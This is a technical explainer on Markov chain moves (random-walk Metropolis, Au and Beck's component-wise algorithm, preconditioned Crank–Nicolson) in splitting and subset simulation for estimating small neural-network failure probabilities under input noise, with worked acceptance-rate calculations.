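# Markov Chain Moves in Splitting and Subset Simulation for Neural Network Failure Probabilities

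## What a Markov chain has to do at each level

Splitting and subset simulation are Monte Carlo methods for estimating very small probabilities. They approach a rare event through a series of less rare events, each nested in the previous one, instead of waiting for it to turn up among random draws. Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951, for the transmission of particles. Fifty years later, the engineers Au and Beck developed a version for buildings and bridges in earthquakes and named it subset simulation. *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities* (Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber, 2011) points out that they made no connection with splitting. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting as a single method. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied this method to neural networks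 in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

### The failure probability and the price of crude sampling

Take an image classifier and a picture xo that it labels correctly. Noise in the camera will change the pixels a little, and one would like to know how often such a change flips the label. The input distribution π0 describes the noisy pictures, for example Gaussian noise around xo. The score function h assigns each input x a number that rises towards failure and passes 0 when the network fails. For classifiers Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use the largest wrong-class output minus the right-class output:

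h(x) = max over k ≠ c of fk(x) − fc(x),

where fk(x) is the network's output for class k and c is the label of xo. If the network gives 0.7 to the right class and 0.2 to its nearest rival, the score is −0.5. The failure probability is p = π0(h > 0), the chance that an input drawn from π0 has a positive score. When π0 is uniform over a region around xo, p is simply the share of the region's volume where the network errs.

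Crude sampling draws N inputs from π0, runs the network on each and reports the fraction that fail. Its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by its mean) is √((1 − p)/(Np)), as Zuev (2015) derives in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*. This error does not depend on the number of input dimensions, which is an advantage, but it grows as p shrinks. With N = 1/p draws, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance of seeing none is about 37%. A coefficient of variation of 10% takes about 100/p draws, which is a million network calls for p = 10⁻⁴ and 10¹⁴ for p = 10⁻¹².

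Webb and colleagues ran into this limit on a small six-input network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Of the properties they tested, 172 had counterexamples. Crude sampling with 10¹⁰ draws per property found none for 8 of the 172, while splitting with 10,000 particles found counterexamples for all of them.

Splitting gets around the 1/p cost with an identity. Choose levels L1 < L2 < … < Lm = 0 on the score. An input above one level is also above every lower level, so

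p = P(h > L1) × P(h > L2 | h > L1) × … × P(h > 0 | h > Lm−1).

Zuev gives the example of a run of m heads with a fair coin, whose tiny probability 2⁻ᵐ is the product of m factors of one half. If each factor is 1/10, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ needs only six, and a modest sample can estimate each of them. In *Bayesian subset simulation*, Bect, Li and Vazquez (2016) calculate that estimating p = 10⁻⁶ with a 10% error takes 29,700 evaluations instead of 10⁸.

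That figure assumes that one evaluation is enough to refresh a particle and that refreshed particles are about as good as independent ones. Neither assumption is safe for a neural network. Webb and colleagues applied 1,000 moves to every particle at every level in their collision experiment. At that rate, the six-level run would need about 27 million calls, most of them for the moves.

The product formula is exact, but using it requires inputs sampled from the conditional distribution at each level L. This distribution, written πL, is π0 restricted to inputs whose score exceeds L and then renormalised. Drawing from π0 and keeping only the inputs that score above L would waste almost every draw at the highest levels, which is the original problem again, so these methods use a Markov chain instead.

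### One level, step by step

Suppose the algorithm has N = 1,000 inputs, called particles, that follow the conditional distribution at the current level and that the network has already scored. The algorithm sets the next level so that the best 100 lie above it, records the factor 100/1,000 = 0.1, and discards the other 900. It then draws 1,000 times with replacement from the 100 survivors, which gives each survivor ten copies on average. Finally, it moves each copy t times by a random rule that keeps it above the new level.

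Copying restores the number of particles but adds no information about the region above the level, so all new information has to come from the moves. An average over 1,000 particles copied from 100 distinct inputs is no more accurate than an average over those 100. Without the moves, the levels would also stop rising almost immediately, because the number of distinct inputs would fall from 1,000 to about 100, then 10, then one, and no particle could ever score higher than the best of the original draws.

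This loop is also used outside machine-learning safety. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) applies it to rare events under a Bayesian posterior, using Markov chain moves to restore diversity after copying. *Hash-augmented adaptive multilevel splitting Monte Carlo algorithm for accurate estimation* (2026) applies it to very small p-values in permutation tests.

### Kernels, invariance and the Metropolis rule

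A kernel K is the random rule by which a Markov chain moves. Given the current input x, K(x, ·) is the probability distribution of the next input. The kernel leaves a distribution π invariant if an input drawn from π still follows π after the move. Splitting needs at least this property for πL, because if the moves pulled the particles away from πL, even slightly, every later factor in the product would be estimated from the wrong distribution.

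Checking invariance directly means integrating over all starting points. Reversibility is a stronger property and easier to check. A kernel is reversible for π if, for every pair of inputs,

π(dx) K(x, dz) = π(dz) K(z, dx).

In equilibrium, then, a move from x to z is as likely as a move from z to x. Invariance follows from summing both sides over all x. The left side becomes the distribution after one move, and the right side becomes π(dz), because the probabilities of moving from z to anywhere, including z itself, add up to 1.

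The Metropolis accept-reject rule turns almost any proposal into a reversible kernel. From x, draw a candidate z from a proposal density q that is symmetric, so that q(z|x) = q(x|z). Move to z with probability min(1, π(z)/π(x)). Otherwise stay at x, and count x again as the chain's next state. The flow from x to z is

π(x) q(z|x) min(1, π(z)/π(x)) = q(z|x) min(π(x), π(z)),

and the right side does not change when x and z swap places. For a proposal without this symmetry, the Metropolis–Hastings version multiplies the ratio by q(x|z)/q(z|x).

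The rule suits splitting well because it uses only a ratio of densities. The density of πL is π0(x)/π0(h > L) above the level and zero elsewhere. The divisor is a small unknown probability, but it cancels in the ratio, so the rule accepts a candidate z with probability min(1, π0(z)/π0(x)) if h(z) > L and rejects it otherwise. *Multilevel Estimation of Rare Events* (Ullmann and Papaioannou, 2014) applies the rule in two stages. The first tests the candidate against π0, which has a known formula and so needs no network call. If the candidate passes, the second stage calls the network once to check whether it lies above the level. The paper uses a Gaussian proposal, now usually called the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson move, that always passes the first test, so a candidate is rejected only if h(z) ≤ L.

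### Why rejecting at the level is enough

The two-stage scheme works for any kernel K that is reversible for π0, wherever K comes from. Define the restricted kernel KL as follows. From an input x above the level, draw z from K(x, ·); go to z if h(z) > L, and stay at x if the score falls to L or below. For two different inputs x and z, both above the level,

πL(dx) KL(x, dz) = π0(dx) K(x, dz) / π0(h > L)
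= π0(dz) K(z, dx) / π0(h > L) = πL(dz) KL(z, dx).

The middle equality holds because K is reversible, and the outer two follow from the definitions. Reversibility also holds trivially when the chain stays where it is. KL is therefore reversible for πL, and so leaves πL invariant. The proof does not depend on the shape of h or the architecture of the network, so the method can treat the network as a black box.

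Even if K leaves the input distribution invariant, it may not preserve the conditional distribution once moves below the level are rejected. Suppose three inputs a, b and c are equally likely, and K always moves a to b, b to c and c to a. This kernel leaves the uniform distribution invariant. If c is below the level, a particle at a moves to b, while a particle at b stays there because its move to c is rejected. After one step every particle is at b, although the conditional distribution gives a and b probability 1/2 each.

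When a proposal fails to land above the level, the particle has to stay where it is, and the repeated input counts as another sample. Redrawing until a candidate lands above the level would make the chain visit inputs close to the threshold too rarely, because it would weight each input by the chance that a proposal from there succeeds.

### Good starting points that are still copies

Markov chain Monte Carlo usually starts from an arbitrary point, so practitioners discard the burn-in, the initial stretch of the chain over which that point's influence fades. Splitting needs no burn-in when the user fixes the levels in advance. If an input follows the conditional distribution at one level and lies above the next, then it follows the conditional distribution at the next, because restricting π0 to h > L1 and then to h > L2 is the same as restricting it to h > L2 directly. The survivors that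 seed the new chains therefore already have the right distribution, and an invariant kernel preserves it. Chiachio, Beck and colleagues (2014) give this argument in *Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation*, and Ullmann and Papaioannou use the established term "perfect simulation" for this.

This argument requires the regions to be nested. Ullmann and Papaioannou also study an estimator that scores the early levels using a coarser, faster model. A seed that passes under the coarse model may not pass under the fine one, so the regions are no longer nested and the chains need burn-in again. The same would probably happen if a small surrogate network scored the early levels in place of the real one. Most practical versions also choose each level from the particles' scores, so the argument holds only approximately for them, but the resulting bias shrinks as N grows.

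Leaving the distribution invariant does not make the particles independent. Ten copies of one seed each have the right distribution, but they are all the same input. A kernel that never moves the particles leaves every distribution invariant and satisfies every condition in the proof above. A useful kernel must also mix well, which means that the chain's position quickly stops depending on where it started.

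The theoretical guarantees hold only in the limit of many moves. Guyader and colleagues show that if the kernel can reach any region in one step, the distribution of the moved copy converges to πL as the number of moves grows, from any starting point above the level. Tit and colleagues prove that convergence to the ideal algorithm is exponentially fast if the proposal density has a uniform lower bound. Neither result establishes whether 20 moves are enough for a given network. Guyader and colleagues found that 20 moves per particle matched the ideal theory closely in a 20-dimensional watermark-detection problem with p ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹, but they call the problem extremely regular and concede that the method does less well in some cases.

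### Two ways to climb

Subset simulation keeps a fixed fraction ρ of its N particles at every level. It places each new level so that ρN particles lie above it, and it stops once at least ρN particles are actual failures. After ℓ intermediate levels, the estimate is ρ^ℓ times the fraction of failures in the last population. A smaller ρ means fewer levels but requires more particles to locate each one, and Zuev reports that ρ = 0.1 is close to optimal. In a two-dimensional example of his, where the true failure probability is near 10⁻¹⁰, a run with 1,000 particles per level needed nine levels and 9,100 evaluations and returned 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰, whereas crude sampling with the same number of evaluations would almost certainly have returned zero.

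Implementations differ in how they refill the population. Au and Beck's original version starts one chain from each seed and keeps every state along it, so with ρ = 0.1 each seed contributes itself and nine successors. Webb and colleagues resample the seeds with replacement, apply t moves to every copy, and keep only the end points. They also had to add a stopping rule, because the algorithm would otherwise keep adding levels forever for a network that never fails. The run stops and returns zero once the running estimate drops below a chosen floor.

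The Last Particle algorithm of Guyader and colleagues replaces only the lowest particle at each step:

1. Draw N particles from π0 and score them.
2. Find the particle with the lowest score and make that score the new level L. If L is above 0, stop.
3. Delete that particle and put in its place a copy of one of the other N − 1, picked at random.
4. Move the copy t times with the kernel that rejects any score at or below L, and return to step 2.

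Each replacement multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, because the lowest of N independent scores cuts off about 1/N of the remaining probability. After M replacements, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)^M. Guyader and colleagues prove that if every replacement were an independent draw from πL and the score had a continuous distribution, −log π0(h > L) would rise at each step by an exponential random variable with mean 1/N. M would then follow a Poisson distribution with mean N log(1/p), and the mean of the estimate would be exactly p. For N = 100 and p = 10⁻¹⁰, the algorithm makes about 2,300 replacements.

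The replacements happen one after another, so a graphics processor can do little of the work in parallel. *Moving Particles* (2014) therefore runs K separate copies of the algorithm and pools their counts. With N particles in each copy, the estimated failure probability is (1 − 1/(KN)) raised to the total number of replacements.

Tit and colleagues report that their Last Particle runs took about four orders of magnitude less computation than the runs of Webb and colleagues. Almost all of the difference comes from the settings. Tit and colleagues used about 2 particles and 50 moves, while Webb and colleagues used roughly 1,000 of each. With the same number of particles N and moves t, the Last Particle algorithm makes about N log(1/p) replacements of t calls each, or about 2.3 times as many calls as subset simulation with resampling at ρ = 0.1. Two particles give a very rough estimate of p,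 but they were enough for Tit and colleagues, who only wanted to know whether p lies below a critical value.

### Gaussian coordinates

Many moves assume that the input distribution is a standard Gaussian, with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. Robustness problems often use another distribution, most commonly uniform noise in a box that lets every pixel vary by at most ε. These moves can still be used after a change of variables. If T is a function such that x = T(G) follows π0 whenever G is standard Gaussian, the whole algorithm can run on G and score each G by h(T(G)). The failure probability is unchanged, and each score still requires one network call.

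For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ the function is x = xo + σG. For the box, let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the chance that such a variable falls below a given value. Φ(G) is uniform between 0 and 1, so 2Φ(G) − 1 is uniform between −1 and 1, and

x = xo + ε(2Φ(G) − 1), coordinate by coordinate.

A coordinate of G = 0 leaves its pixel unchanged, and G = 1.5 shifts it by 0.87ε. (Tit and colleagues print the inverse function Φ⁻¹ in this formula, evidently by mistake.) For uniform noise in a Euclidean ball of radius ε in n dimensions, they draw a vector of n + 2 Gaussian coordinates, divide it by its length, keep the first n coordinates and multiply them by ε. Correlated inputs need more complex transformations, such as the Rosenblatt and Nataf transformations of reliability engineering.

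In the new coordinates, no proposal can leave the box, however large the step, so the algorithm needs no separate boundary check. But a small step in G moves a pixel about 90 times less at G = 3 than at G = 0, so a chain whose steps look large enough in Gaussian coordinates may barely change pixels that are already near the edge of their range.

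## Random-walk Metropolis and its component-wise version

The simplest kernel for moving the particles is random-walk Metropolis, which adds noise to the current input and then applies the Metropolis rule. For a standard Gaussian input distribution in d dimensions, one move from x has three steps:

1. Draw a vector N of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and propose z = x + sN, where s is the step size.
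2. Keep z as a candidate with probability min(1, π0(z)/π0(x)), which here equals min(1, exp((|x|² − |z|²)/2)). Otherwise the move ends at x, without a network call.
3. Run the network on z. Go to z if h(z) > L, and stay at x if not.

This works well for a handful of inputs, but for an image with thousands of pixels, nearly every move ends at step 2 unless s is tiny. Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015) explain in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation* that this is why Au and Beck replaced the standard algorithm in their original subset simulation paper.

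### The acceptance rate for Gaussian inputs

Suppose x follows the unrestricted Gaussian distribution. The rule accepts every proposal that lands closer to the origin than x, and some that land farther away. Because the kernel is reversible, accepted outward moves are as frequent as accepted inward ones. The acceptance rate is therefore exactly twice the probability that a proposal lands closer to the origin.

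The squared length of the proposal is

|z|² = |x|² + 2s(x·N) + s²|N|²,

so z is closer than x when x·N/|N| < −s|N|/2. The left side is the component of x along the direction of the step. Since x is standard Gaussian, this component is a standard Gaussian number whatever the direction. The length |N| is close to √d when d is large. The chance of landing closer is then about Φ(−s√d/2), and

acceptance rate ≈ 2Φ(−s√d/2).

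A random step in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to x, so it nearly always leads outwards. With d = 784 and s = 1, both x and the step have a length of about 28, and the proposal has a length of about 40, where the density is lower by a factor of e³⁹². Papaioannou and colleagues derive an exact acceptance formula for s = 1 from a given starting point. Averaged over starting points, the rate at d = 784 is about 10⁻³⁹. (The approximation above gives an even smaller number, because it ignores the rare short steps that account for most acceptances in this extreme case.)

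The table applies the formula to three standard image datasets: MNIST's handwritten digits (28 × 28 grey pixels), CIFAR-10's colour photographs (32 × 32 × 3 values) and ImageNet's photographs at their usual size (224 × 224 × 3 values).

| Images | d | Acceptance at s = 0.1 | Acceptance at s = 0.01 | Step for 23% acceptance | Correlation with the start after 1,000 such steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
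| MNIST | 784 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.085 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.006 | 0.78 | 0.043 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 10⁻⁸³ | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.996 |

The last two columns are based on a 1997 theorem of Roberts, Gelman and Gilks, summarised in *Optimal Scaling of Random Walk Metropolis Algorithms with Discontinuous Target Densities* (Neal, Roberts and Yuen, 2012). If the step size is l/√d, each coordinate behaves for large d like a continuous diffusion whose speed is 2l²Φ(−l/2) per d moves. The speed is greatest at l = 2.38, where the walk accepts 23.4% of its proposals. For a Gaussian, the correlation between a coordinate's current and starting values then falls roughly as exp(−0.66t/d) after t moves, so it takes about 1.5d moves to shrink to a third, or some 230,000 moves for an ImageNet photograph.

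These figures leave out the score test, which can only slow the chain further. They also assume typical Gaussian inputs, whereas the particles have scores above a level, but this often changes the acceptance rate only slightly. For example, if the score is linear and the level has probability 10⁻¹⁰, the particles lie about 6.4 standard deviations out along one direction, which adds about 40 to a squared length of 784.

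### Uniform noise in a box

The walk does worse when the input distribution is uniform in a box. We scale lengths so that each side of the box is 1, and draw the noise in each coordinate uniformly between −s and s. The density ratio is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, so step 2 rejects a proposal exactly when at least one coordinate falls outside the box's range.

A shift of size δ pushes a coordinate out of the unit interval for a share |δ| of starting points, and the average of |δ| is s/2. All d coordinates must stay inside, so

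acceptance rate = (1 − s/2)^d ≈ e^(−ds/2).

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the exponent is about −0.8ds instead. At s = 0.01, or 1% of the box's width, the walk with uniform noise accepts 2% of its proposals on MNIST, 2 × 10⁻⁷ on CIFAR-10 and about 10⁻³²⁸ on ImageNet. To keep the acceptance rate steady as d grows, s has to shrink like 1/d, faster than the 1/√d needed when the input distribution is Gaussian.

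Neal and colleagues prove that s = 4/d is optimal for such a distribution and gives an acceptance rate of e⁻², or 13.5%. This s is half a percent of the box's width on MNIST and less than 0.003% on ImageNet. The number of moves needed to explore the box grows like d², compared with d for smooth densities. The density's sudden drop at the walls seems to matter more than the bounded range. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the generalizability of the optimal 0.234 acceptance rate in random-walk Metropolis*, simulated inputs that also lie between 0 and 1 but whose density falls to zero at both ends. The best acceptance rate in 100 dimensions was 0.216, close to the optimal 0.234 for smooth densities.

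The chance of acceptance also varies widely between particles around this average. Only coordinates within s of a wall can leave the box, and at s = 4/d their number varies around a mean of 8. Each of them multiplies the chance of acceptance by a factor between 1/2 and 1, depending on its distance from the wall. A particle with many pixels close to the walls can therefore remain in place for a long time, and in splitting, all copies of such a seed start with the same low chance of acceptance.

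Neal and colleagues offer two remedies, each of which can save a factor of order d: transforming the box to an unbounded space, as the Gaussian coordinates described earlier do, or updating only a few coordinates at a time. The second remedy is much less useful for a neural network if every small update needs its own score test, since updating an MNIST image one pixel at a time would take 784 network calls per pass.

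### The walk on neural networks

Webb and colleagues moved their particles with a uniform random walk in which each chain has its own radius. After every round of moves, the program halves the radius of any chain that accepted fewer than 23.4% of its proposals and multiplies the radius of every other chain by 1.02. It takes 35 increases to undo one halving, so a radius that has become too small will barely recover within a run of 10 or 20 levels. Webb and colleagues moved every particle at each level, not just the replaced ones, to limit how much correlation builds up from level to level.

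The first comparison was with formal verification, which proves whether a counterexample exists. Besides the 172 collision properties described earlier, the benchmark contains 328 without counterexamples. Splitting returned zero for all 328, as any sampler must when there are no counterexamples to find. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for crude sampling.

At ρ = 0.1, the number of moves made little difference on this network. With 100, 250 or 1,000 moves, the estimates stayed within roughly 20% of the crude ones wherever crude sampling was reliable. This is probably because there are only six inputs. By the box formula, a step of 0.4 times the width then still has an acceptance rate of 26%, so 100 moves can take a particle far from its starting point. At ρ = 0.5, more moves improved the estimates. Increasing the number of particles from 1,000 to 100,000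 had no discernible effect on the average estimate at any setting, so extra particles could not remove the remaining errors.

The harder tests used images with uniform noise in a box. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network had two hidden layers of 256 units each. The runs used 10,000 particles, ρ = 0.1, and up to 1,000 moves on MNIST or 2,000 on CIFAR-10. Webb and colleagues tried ten test images at several noise widths. On MNIST, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 has about four times as many inputs and needed more moves. For the rarest events on CIFAR-10, estimates from short and long chains differed by up to several powers of ten.

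The largest network was a DenseNet with about 2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's. Only 300 particles fit in memory at once. A splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, and a crude Monte Carlo estimate with 5 million draws took about an hour.

On all three datasets, splitting agreed with crude sampling where the two could be compared. That comparison covered only the larger probabilities, because crude sampling's relative error reaches 10% at p = 2 × 10⁻⁸ with 5 billion draws and at p = 2 × 10⁻⁵ with 5 million. The splitting estimates went down to about 10⁻²⁰ on MNIST. For probabilities too small to compare, the evidence is that the estimates stabilized as the number of moves grew and that 30 repeated runs agreed closely. The stabilization is stronger evidence, because repeated runs with the same slow kernel can agree on a wrong value.

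The good results on MNIST are a little surprising given the box formula. If the proposals were plain uniform steps, an acceptance rate of 23.4% in 784 dimensions would require a radius of about 0.4% of the width. After 1,000 moves, a typical pixel would be only 3% of the width from where it started, and most refreshed images would be near-copies of their seeds.

However, the estimate depends only on the scores, which don't need to move as far. For a roughly linear score, 1,000 such moves would shift a particle's score by about 0.11 standard deviations, measured under the input distribution, and 100 moves would shift it by only 0.04. Above a level of probability 10⁻⁶, scores typically exceed the threshold by about 0.2 standard deviations, so 1,000 moves would refresh them fairly well. This probably explains much of the agreement, though moves this short would be of little use for reaching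 a second failure region far from the first.

Webb and colleagues also tracked the robustness of a small MNIST convolutional network during training with the method of Wong and Kolter (2018), which can certify that no counterexample exists within a given distance of an image. They measured 50 test images at noise widths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and counted an image as robust if the running estimate fell below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Training made the network more robust at width 0.2, but at 0.3 robustness began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. Splitting did not run out of memory at any of these widths, but the certification method did at 0.2 and 0.3, and also at 0.1 before the 32nd pass.

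Certification may miss robust images, so it gives a lower bound on the share of images that are robust. Splitting always counts a robust image as robust, so it gives an upper bound. Webb and colleagues write that lowering the floor can tighten this upper bound at will. That is true only if the chains find the counterexamples that exist. If the chains get stuck, the estimated failure probability will fall to any floor, however low, and the image will be counted as robust.

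Tit and colleagues attribute 1,000 particles and 1,000 moves to this design, which amounts to a million network calls per level. In the original experiments, the DenseNet runs needed up to 600,000 calls per level, and the MNIST runs with 1,000 moves needed 10 million. At ρ = 0.1, an MNIST estimate near 10⁻²⁰ takes about 20 levels and so nearly 200 million calls.

Webb and colleagues chose the random walk because it was simple and already worked well in their tests, but they did not present it as the best available kernel. They suggested that Langevin and Hamiltonian moves, which use the network's gradients, could reduce the number of steps. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) later used gradients, which backpropagation computes efficiently.

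### Accepting one coordinate at a time

Because the density test is free of network calls, a sampler can do a great deal of moving under π0 alone and run the network only once, at the end. Au and Beck's component-wise algorithm of 2001, known in engineering as modified Metropolis, works this way. Zuev describes one move from x as follows:

1. For each coordinate k, draw a proposal ηk from a symmetric one-dimensional distribution centred at xk, such as a Gaussian with standard deviation σ or a uniform distribution.
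2. Set the candidate's coordinate ξk to ηk with probability min(1, φ(ηk)/φ(xk)), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Otherwise set ξk = xk.
3. When all d coordinates are done, run the network once on the candidate ξ. Go to ξ if h(ξ) > L, and stay at x if not.

Each coordinate's update is an ordinary Metropolis move, reversible for that coordinate's Gaussian. The coordinates are independent under π0 and are updated independently, so the combined update is reversible for π0. The rejection step at the level requires only this reversibility. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) also gives a direct proof.

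The component-wise version greatly improves on the full-vector walk. At σ = 1, each coordinate's proposal is accepted about 70% of the time, regardless of d. On an MNIST image, each candidate therefore changes about 550 of the 784 pixels substantially, whereas the full-vector walk with the same step size would accept one proposal in 10³⁹. The advantage also holds in a box, because a coordinate keeps its old value if its proposal falls outside, while the others can still move. Each move requires d one-dimensional tests, which take negligible compute compared with running a large network.

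The repair works only if the coordinates are independent under π0. Zuev and colleagues treat this as a mild assumption, because simulations usually generate dependent inputs from independent ones. But if camera noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels and the algorithm uses each pixel's own distribution in step 2, the particles will drift towards uncorrelated noise, and the estimate will be for a different input distribution. In such cases, the user must first transform the problem to independent coordinates and move in those.

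The user must also choose the proposals, and Au and Beck found that their spread matters much more than their shape. Zuev and colleagues studied the best spread in 1,000 dimensions for two artificial failure regions, a half-space (where the score is linear) and the outside of a ball. They used six levels, each ten times rarer than the last. For each level, they looked for the σ that minimised how much correlation within the chains inflates the error of the estimate.

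The best spread σ fell as the levels rose, towards about 0.4 for the half-space and 0.3 for the ball. Spreads far below the optimum were much worse than spreads above it. At p = 10⁻⁶ with 1,000 particles per level, the best spreads gave a coefficient of variation about 80% as large as σ = 1 did, so σ = 1 would need roughly 1.6 times as many particles for the same accuracy. This loss is modest compared with the failure of the full-vector walk. However, the best σ differs between problems and takes a lot of computation to find directly, so Zuev and colleagues recommend adjusting σ according to the acceptance rate instead.

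The best spread declines because of the score test, which the component-wise algorithm does not change. For a linear score that depends a little on every coordinate, the candidate's score at σ = 1 has a correlation of about 0.78 with the current one. A particle at the 10⁻⁶ level has a score 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, so its candidates' scores average about 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.63, and only about 5% of them clear the level. At σ = 0.4 the correlation is 0.94 and about 20% clear it. Any kernel that leaves the Gaussian distribution invariant pulls extreme scores back towards the mean in this way, so high levels need smaller steps even when the density test is no longer an obstacle.

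The algorithm's behavior also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the same linear score depended on only one pixel. At σ = 1, half of the candidates from a particle at the 10⁻⁶ level would now clear the level, but in most of these the density test would have rejected the change to that pixel, leaving the score unchanged. A high acceptance rate can therefore occur with very little movement in the score. Rotating the input space can turn the earlier case into this one, even though it leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged.

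Several later variants are meant to waste fewer moves. In delayed rejection, a candidate that fails the score test is followed by a second attempt from a different set of proposals, with acceptance ratios adjusted to keep the conditional distribution invariant. Zuev and colleagues note that this generally produces less correlated particles but takes more computation, since each second attempt must also be scored. Papaioannou and colleagues instead replaced the coordinate-by-coordinate test with a proposal that already preserves the Gaussian distribution and changes every coordinate at once.

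## Proposals that preserve the input distribution

The random walk loses most of its proposals because noise of standard deviation s raises the squared length of a typical Gaussian input x from about d to about d(1 + s²). Dividing the noisy input by √(1 + s²) brings the length back to where it was. The result is the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson (pCN) proposal,

x′ = (x + sξ)/√(1 + s²),

where ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. With ρ = 1/√(1 + s²), the same proposal reads

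x′ = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) ξ.

Here ρ is the correlation between each coordinate's old and new values. At ρ = 1 the input does not move, and at ρ = 0 the proposal is an independent draw from π0. A step of s = 0.3 corresponds to ρ = 0.958.

A pCN move in splitting has only two steps. The sampler first computes x′ and runs the network on it. It then moves to x′ if h(x′) > L and stays at x otherwise.

### Why only the score test remains

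Suppose x follows the standard Gaussian distribution. Each coordinate of x′ then has mean 0 and variance ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, so x′ is standard Gaussian too. For reversibility, the pair must also look the same in either order. Multiplying the density of x by the density of proposing z from x gives

π0(x) q(z|x) ∝ exp(−(|x|² − 2ρ x·z + |z|²) / (2(1 − ρ²))).

The right side does not change when x and z swap, so the proposal is reversible for π0. The Metropolis–Hastings ratio for π0 equals 1 for every pair of inputs, so the density test never rejects a candidate. As shown earlier, a kernel that is reversible for π0 becomes reversible for πL once it rejects every candidate at or below the level.

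The move also allows a different ρ for each coordinate, or a matrix R in place of ρ, with noise of covariance I − RRᵀ. Papaioannou and colleagues presented the matrix version for arbitrary R, but Au (2016), in *On MCMC algorithm for Subset Simulation*, showed that R must be symmetric, because otherwise the move is not reversible and the algorithm is biased. For example, rotating every input by 90 degrees in some plane leaves the Gaussian distribution invariant, but rejections at the level then distort it. The rotation is the continuous counterpart of the cycle a → b → c → a in the earlier example, where rejections cause the same distortion.

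The user may also draw ρ at random before each move, as long as the draw does not depend on the current input. *MCMC Methods for Functions* (Cotter, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) proves that this keeps the proposal reversible. A chain can therefore mix long and short steps.

### One formula, several discoveries

Researchers in at least three fields arrived at this move. Papaioannou and colleagues credit it to Neal's *Regression and Classification Using Gaussian Process Priors* (1998), which concerns Bayesian models that put a Gaussian distribution on an unknown function. Murray, Adams and MacKay write in *Elliptical slice sampling* (2010) that Neal reported the move was many times faster for some classifiers of this kind than Gibbs sampling, which updates one variable at a time.

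Cotter and colleagues reached the same formula from a differential equation, and the name comes from their derivation. The equation pulls x towards the origin while adding noise, and its solution preserves the Gaussian distribution exactly. A computer has to follow it in steps of some length δ. The obvious scheme, x′ = (1 − δ)x + √(2δ) ξ, gives each coordinate a variance of 1 + δ² instead of 1, and over thousands of coordinates this small error leads to many rejections. The Crank–Nicolson scheme computes the pull from the average of the old and new positions:

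x′ = x − δ(x + x′)/2 + √(2δ) ξ.

Solving for x′ gives the pCN formula with ρ = (2 − δ)/(2 + δ), and the variance is exactly 1 for every δ. "Preconditioned" means that the noise has the same covariance as the Gaussian distribution being preserved. (The move is also a special case of the Hamiltonian moves discussed later.)

Guyader and colleagues used the version with s in splitting for their watermark detector, where failure is a false alarm on an unmarked file. *Sequential Monte Carlo for rare event estimation* (Cérou, del Moral and colleagues, 2012) studied splitting for watermarking and the related problem of fingerprinting digital content, and its numerical results came close to the idealised theory.

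Papaioannou and colleagues brought this move into subset simulation under the name "conditional sampling". Their method treats the current input and the candidate as jointly Gaussian with a chosen correlation, and draws the candidate from its distribution conditional on the current input.

Au and Patelli, in *Rare Event Simulation in Finite-Infinite Dimensional Space*, also derived the pCN move, starting from Au and Beck's component-wise algorithm. They wrote each Gaussian coordinate as a sum of n′ hidden Gaussian variables, divided by √n′, which leaves the coordinate's distribution and the failure probability unchanged. They then applied the component-wise algorithm to the hidden variables and let n′ tend to infinity. Some hidden variables accept their proposals and others do not, but the change in the coordinate is the sum of many small changes. In the limit, a coordinate with current value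 x moves to a new value that is Gaussian with mean ax and variance 1 − a², which is a pCN move with ρ = a.

In this limit, component-wise moves correspond to pCN with ρ equal to the correlation between their successive linear scores, given earlier as 0.78 at a proposal standard deviation of 1. Widening the component-wise proposal cannot lower this correlation below about 0.6, because very wide proposals mostly fail the density test. With pCN, the user can choose any ρ directly.

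Papaioannou and colleagues compared conditional sampling at ρ = 0.8 with the component-wise algorithm at standard deviation 1, using 1,000 particles per level and 500 repeated runs. On a linear score, the coefficients of variation were similar in all dimensions above about five. Au and Patelli's conversion helps explain this, since it shows that the two settings give nearly the same move. So pCN greatly improves on the full-vector random walk, but its main advantages over the component-wise algorithm are its simplicity and direct control over ρ. Unlike that algorithm, it also treats all directions alike when ρ is the same for every coordinate.

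### What "dimension-free" covers

Papers often describe pCN as dimension-free, which is exactly true for the input distribution. Whether the input has 10 dimensions or 150,528, the density test never rejects a candidate, and without a score test each coordinate's correlation with its starting value falls to ρᵗ after t moves.

Cotter and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a fluid mechanics problem where the unknown is the initial velocity of a fluid on a grid. As they refined the grid, the random walk needed ever smaller steps to keep the same acceptance rate. The acceptance curves of pCN converged, so one step size worked on every grid. They also proved that on an infinitely fine grid the random walk rejects every proposal.

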